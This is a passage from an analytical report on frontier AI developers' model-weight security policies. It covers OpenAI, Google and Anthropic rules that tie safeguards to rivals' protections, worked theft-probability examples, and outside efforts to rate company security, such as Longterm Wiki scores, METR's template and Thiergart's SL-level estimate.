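All three companies have rules that depend on how well rivals protect their models. Google may accept its own security if similar models elsewhere are protected equally well. Under certain conditions, Anthropic must match the strong safeguards of competitors whose models can automate AI research.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than" the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

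OpenAI's rule is more careful than Google's, which doesn't require the company to announce that it has relied on a comparison. OpenAI's rule also requires more information, because the company would have to know that a rival's defences were weak and then show that its own were better. Yet when OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose, the framework only has them review "any public evidence" of those companies' safeguards. For the security of weights, that evidence is little more than the table of eight measures, in which many cells read "not mentioned". A developer that took silence as evidence of weakness could lower its own standards because a rival had kept its security measures private.

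Another flaw in a rule that allows matching is that it sets no minimum. If two developers each judged their security adequate because it matched the other's, any level would satisfy both, even a very low one. OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead is better, but without the separate condition about overall risk, it would still allow a company to lower its security to just above a careless rival's.

Lowering security to match the weakest company can make theft more likely overall, even if a thief could already steal an equivalent model from that company. Suppose three companies hold equally dangerous models, and a criminal group tries to steal all three. The attempts are independent, with a 10 per cent chance of success at each of two companies and a 30 per cent chance at the third. The group's chance of getting at least one model is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7), or about 43 per cent. If the two stronger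 companies lowered their security to match the weakest, that chance would rise to about 66 per cent.

The same numbers help to assess Google's view that its recommendations achieve little unless the whole field applies them. If the group has a 30 per cent chance of getting each of the three companies' models, its chance of getting at least one is 66 per cent. That falls to 56 per cent if one company cuts its own figure to 10 per cent, and to 27 per cent if all three do. One company acting alone therefore reduces the risk, but by much less than all three acting together.

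If the group instead attacks only the easiest target, one company's improvement sends the thieves to another company, and their chance of success stays at 30 per cent until the last company improves. Google's view fits thieves who would accept any dangerous model, but it fits less well when an attacker wants a particular company's model or has already bribed one of its employees.

A company that wants the whole field to improve its security together needs a way to tell whether the others have improved theirs. If a rival announced that it had reached level 3, Google could not tell from the label whether the rival had adopted anything like the measures Google associates with that level.

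### What outside raters have measured

Some outsiders have tried to grade the companies anyway. The online Longterm Wiki lists scores for how well 16 companies have kept voluntary safety commitments. The average score for model weight security is 17 per cent, the lowest of the five areas in its table, compared with 62 per cent for red-teaming and 71 per cent for sharing safety research. Anthropic scores highest on weight security, at 75 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies score zero.

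The scores probably reflect what each company has made public, since the 11 companies with zeros are very unlikely to leave their weights unprotected. If so, a company with excellent but secret defences would also get zero. The overall average is misleading too, because hardly any company scores near it. With 11 companies at zero and Anthropic at 75 per cent, the other four must average about 49 per cent. The wiki is a secondary source, and its table is better evidence of how little companies disclose than of who has the best security.

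METR has instead looked for what the policies share. Its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), the August version of its template for developers, draws partly on its survey of common elements in AI safety policies. Such a survey can show that two companies both promise to protect their weights, but not whose weights would be harder to steal. The template could help more with comparison. If two developers adopted the same sentence about RAND's SL3 goals, they would be making the same promise, although each would still judge for itself whether it had kept it.

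Experts with inside contacts can estimate the levels that companies have actually reached, but few of these estimates are public. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave one in *Security*, a talk from May of that year. Thiergart thought that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and "getting solidly to SL3", that a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind.

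Thiergart had worked with AI companies on their security, so her estimate deserves some weight. But it was one person's impression, and she noted that this information was not public. She named no companies, so the estimate can't rank developers. She introduced RAND's levels by their attackers, but "finishing SL2" sounds more like completing a list of measures, which a company could do without being able to stop the attacker. The estimate is also more than 18 months old, and both attackers and defences have changed since.

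Google's label of 2+ doesn't confirm Thiergart's estimate, even though both fall between SL2 and SL3, because the label is a target and she was estimating what companies had already achieved.

Two details in the talk are more informative than the overall estimate. Thiergart said that some researchers still had model weights on their laptops. RAND's SL2 list calls for storing weights only on servers, so a company with weights on laptops had not implemented all of SL2, whatever level it believed it had reached. She also pointed out that an engineer at Google, which most people regard as a leader in security, had stolen more than 500 documents about chip design. That theft didn't involve model weights, but it is a reason not to rank companies by reputation.
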